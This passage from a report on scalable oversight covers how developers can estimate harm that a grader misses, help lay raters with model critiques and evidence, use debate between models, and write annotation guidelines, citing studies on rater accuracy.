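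The developer must know each answer's chance of being selected for expert review. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* uses a related formula to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. It divides each human correction by the probability that the text was selected, so corrections to texts that were less likely to be selected count for more. This way, a developer can send experts more of the cases on which models disagree and still learn about those on which they agree, provided that every case has some chance of selection.

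The harms that the grader misses are still hard to measure. In about two out of three samples of 155 unflagged answers, experts would find none of the 50 harmful answers the grader missed, and the estimate would be too low. If they found one, it would represent about 125 answers and add 0.6 points to the estimate. A standard error of 0.45 points doesn't show this unevenness, so the developer should also report how many harmful answers experts found in the unflagged sample.

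None of these calculations makes the individual grades more accurate, so a model trained on them still learns from every false alarm and missed warning. The method also treats expert labels as correct, so the estimate will leave out any harm the experts overlook, however many grades it uses. A developer should draw a new expert sample when it changes the model or the grader, since the old corrections may no longer apply.

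### Critiques and evidence for less expert raters

A developer can also try to improve cheaper judgments. A lay rater who has never heard of warfarin doesn't know to look for a drug interaction, but a model might flag one, and the rater could then check it in a reliable source.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that non-experts who could question an imperfect chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or unaided people. Later work by Recchia and colleagues suggests that part of such gains may come from people deferring to the model when they don't know the answer, rather than from catching its mistakes.

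CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, writes critiques of another model's computer code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critiques by models have helped people find flaws in code and in summaries, but the critics can also invent problems. Jain and colleagues summarise the CriticGPT results less favourably, saying that the model outperformed individual people but that people working with it did not outperform the model alone. They also mention a trade-off: more comprehensive critiques contain more invented problems. A programmer can test whether a reported bug is real, but a lay rater reading a critique of a medical answer may have to take it on trust, and an invented problem would then enter the training data as a real one.

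Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help mislead people. They showed groups of Prolific raters different parts of their fact-checking model's output and compared these groups with one that had no help. The main results come from the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident.

Showing raters only the search results and quotations from web pages worked best. When the model's own verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the model was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were correct 84 to 86% of the time when the model was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. All the groups had read warnings that the model's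 output could be misleading.

When several raters judged each sentence with only the evidence to help them, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the model's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when the raters had no help. This was fairly close to the 93.5% that perfect raters could have reached.

In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output with the model's confidence made raters less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the help it gives raters still works. Combining the practised raters' unaided verdicts with the model's gave 90.3% accuracy, one point more than before the extra practice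 and one point less than raters had reached earlier with the evidence.

These raters were checking facts they could look up online. Jain and colleagues did not test whether quotations would help a lay person judge whether a warning is missing, where the relevant page may never appear in the search results. The raters' answers were also scored against those of other human raters, whom the researchers describe as high-quality, so some apparent errors may have been defensible.

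Experts can follow bad advice despite their professional training. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which a language model's erroneous suggestions lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult the model. A developer that shows its experts a model's verdict to save time may lose some of the independent judgment it is paying for. Having experts record their own verdict first reduces this risk but gives up the time saved.

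### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing model points it out. If one model argues that ibuprofen is safe for the man with the sore knee, the other can reply that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, so the judge knows to look up that interaction.

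Experiments with human judges have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), and that judges who were highly confident afterwards were more often right. It also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the data don't support the claim. The percentages are consistent with 92 judgments in the first comparison and 89 in the second, in which case the second increase would amount to seven judgments.

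Jain and colleagues tried a short form of debate with their fact-checkers, showing them one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The arguments neither helped nor misled the raters, who may have ignored them. From their review of earlier research, they conclude that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. That fairly well describes a lay person judging medical advice, as long as one of the debaters knows the relevant fact and mentions it. If neither model mentions warfarin, for example, the debate gives the judge no more reason to think of it.

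Developers would also like models to judge the debates, because human judges are slow and expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that weaker models did not benefit from debate as people did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported more favourable results for claims about COVID-19. After a debate, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of the claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The models may have scored higher because they knew more about COVID-19, rather than because they followed the arguments better.

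*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses the judge's verdicts as a reward for training. It also cites 2025 research that compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate may therefore be least reliable with the models whose answers experts find hardest to check.

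### Preparing the guidelines before experts start

Some expert time goes into disagreements that clearer instructions would have prevented. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a workflow for avoiding this, which they developed while building a language model at Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal and news information:

1. The developer recruits experts in the exact speciality.
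2. A language model drafts the guidelines from a description of the task, the possible labels and known borderline cases. People revise the draft, and a model then checks it for common faults, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and missing borderline cases.
3. The experts independently label a small shared batch, which the developer has chosen to be varied and full of difficult cases.
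4. They discuss their disagreements, and the developer updates the guidelines.
5. The experts label the full set independently.
6. The developer measures agreement and sends back only the disputed answers for discussion. If two experts can't agree, a neutral expert, whom the developer has appointed in advance, decides.

The list of faults comes from earlier research by Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one of these faults in 77% of the rating guidelines they examined from leading language-research conferences. Chen and colleagues use a model for only part of the check, because they think people have to look for ethical problems and unconscious bias themselves.

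The last step has the same weakness as sending experts only the cases on which models disagree, because nobody rechecks an error that all the experts made. Randomly checking undisputed answers would catch some of these errors, but it would take more expert time.

Chen and colleagues recommend the workflow from experience and do not report how much it raises agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives some evidence that better instructions help. Its three authors labelled texts from a study of international crises, rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Their agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had already seen the texts and knew why they had written each rule, so experts new to a project would probably gain less. Agreement between the authors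 and most of the recent models also rose, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Experts can also improve instructions by concentrating on the cases where models disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this by having models identify tutors' teaching strategies in transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had written a short set of instructions and improved it over six months of weekly meetings. The researchers went back to the first version, had six models use it to label 6,595 utterances, and found the ones on which the models disagreed most. In one approach, experts answered a model's questions about how to handle such cases. In another, they labelled the cases themselves and gave their reasons. A model then used the answers or reasons to rewrite the instructions.

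| Instructions given to the models | Labels that matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions (best setting) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

The rewriting took only a few more hours of expert time. Automatic methods for improving the instructions without expert labels produced worse results than the original version. The models had found the difficult cases, but experts still had to decide them.

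The six-month version may have done poorly partly because its authors wrote it for people who had taken part in their discussions, while a model wrote the other versions for models. The experts who gave feedback already knew the task, so newcomers might need more than a few hours. Even with the best instructions, the models' labels differed from the experts' about 35% of the time.
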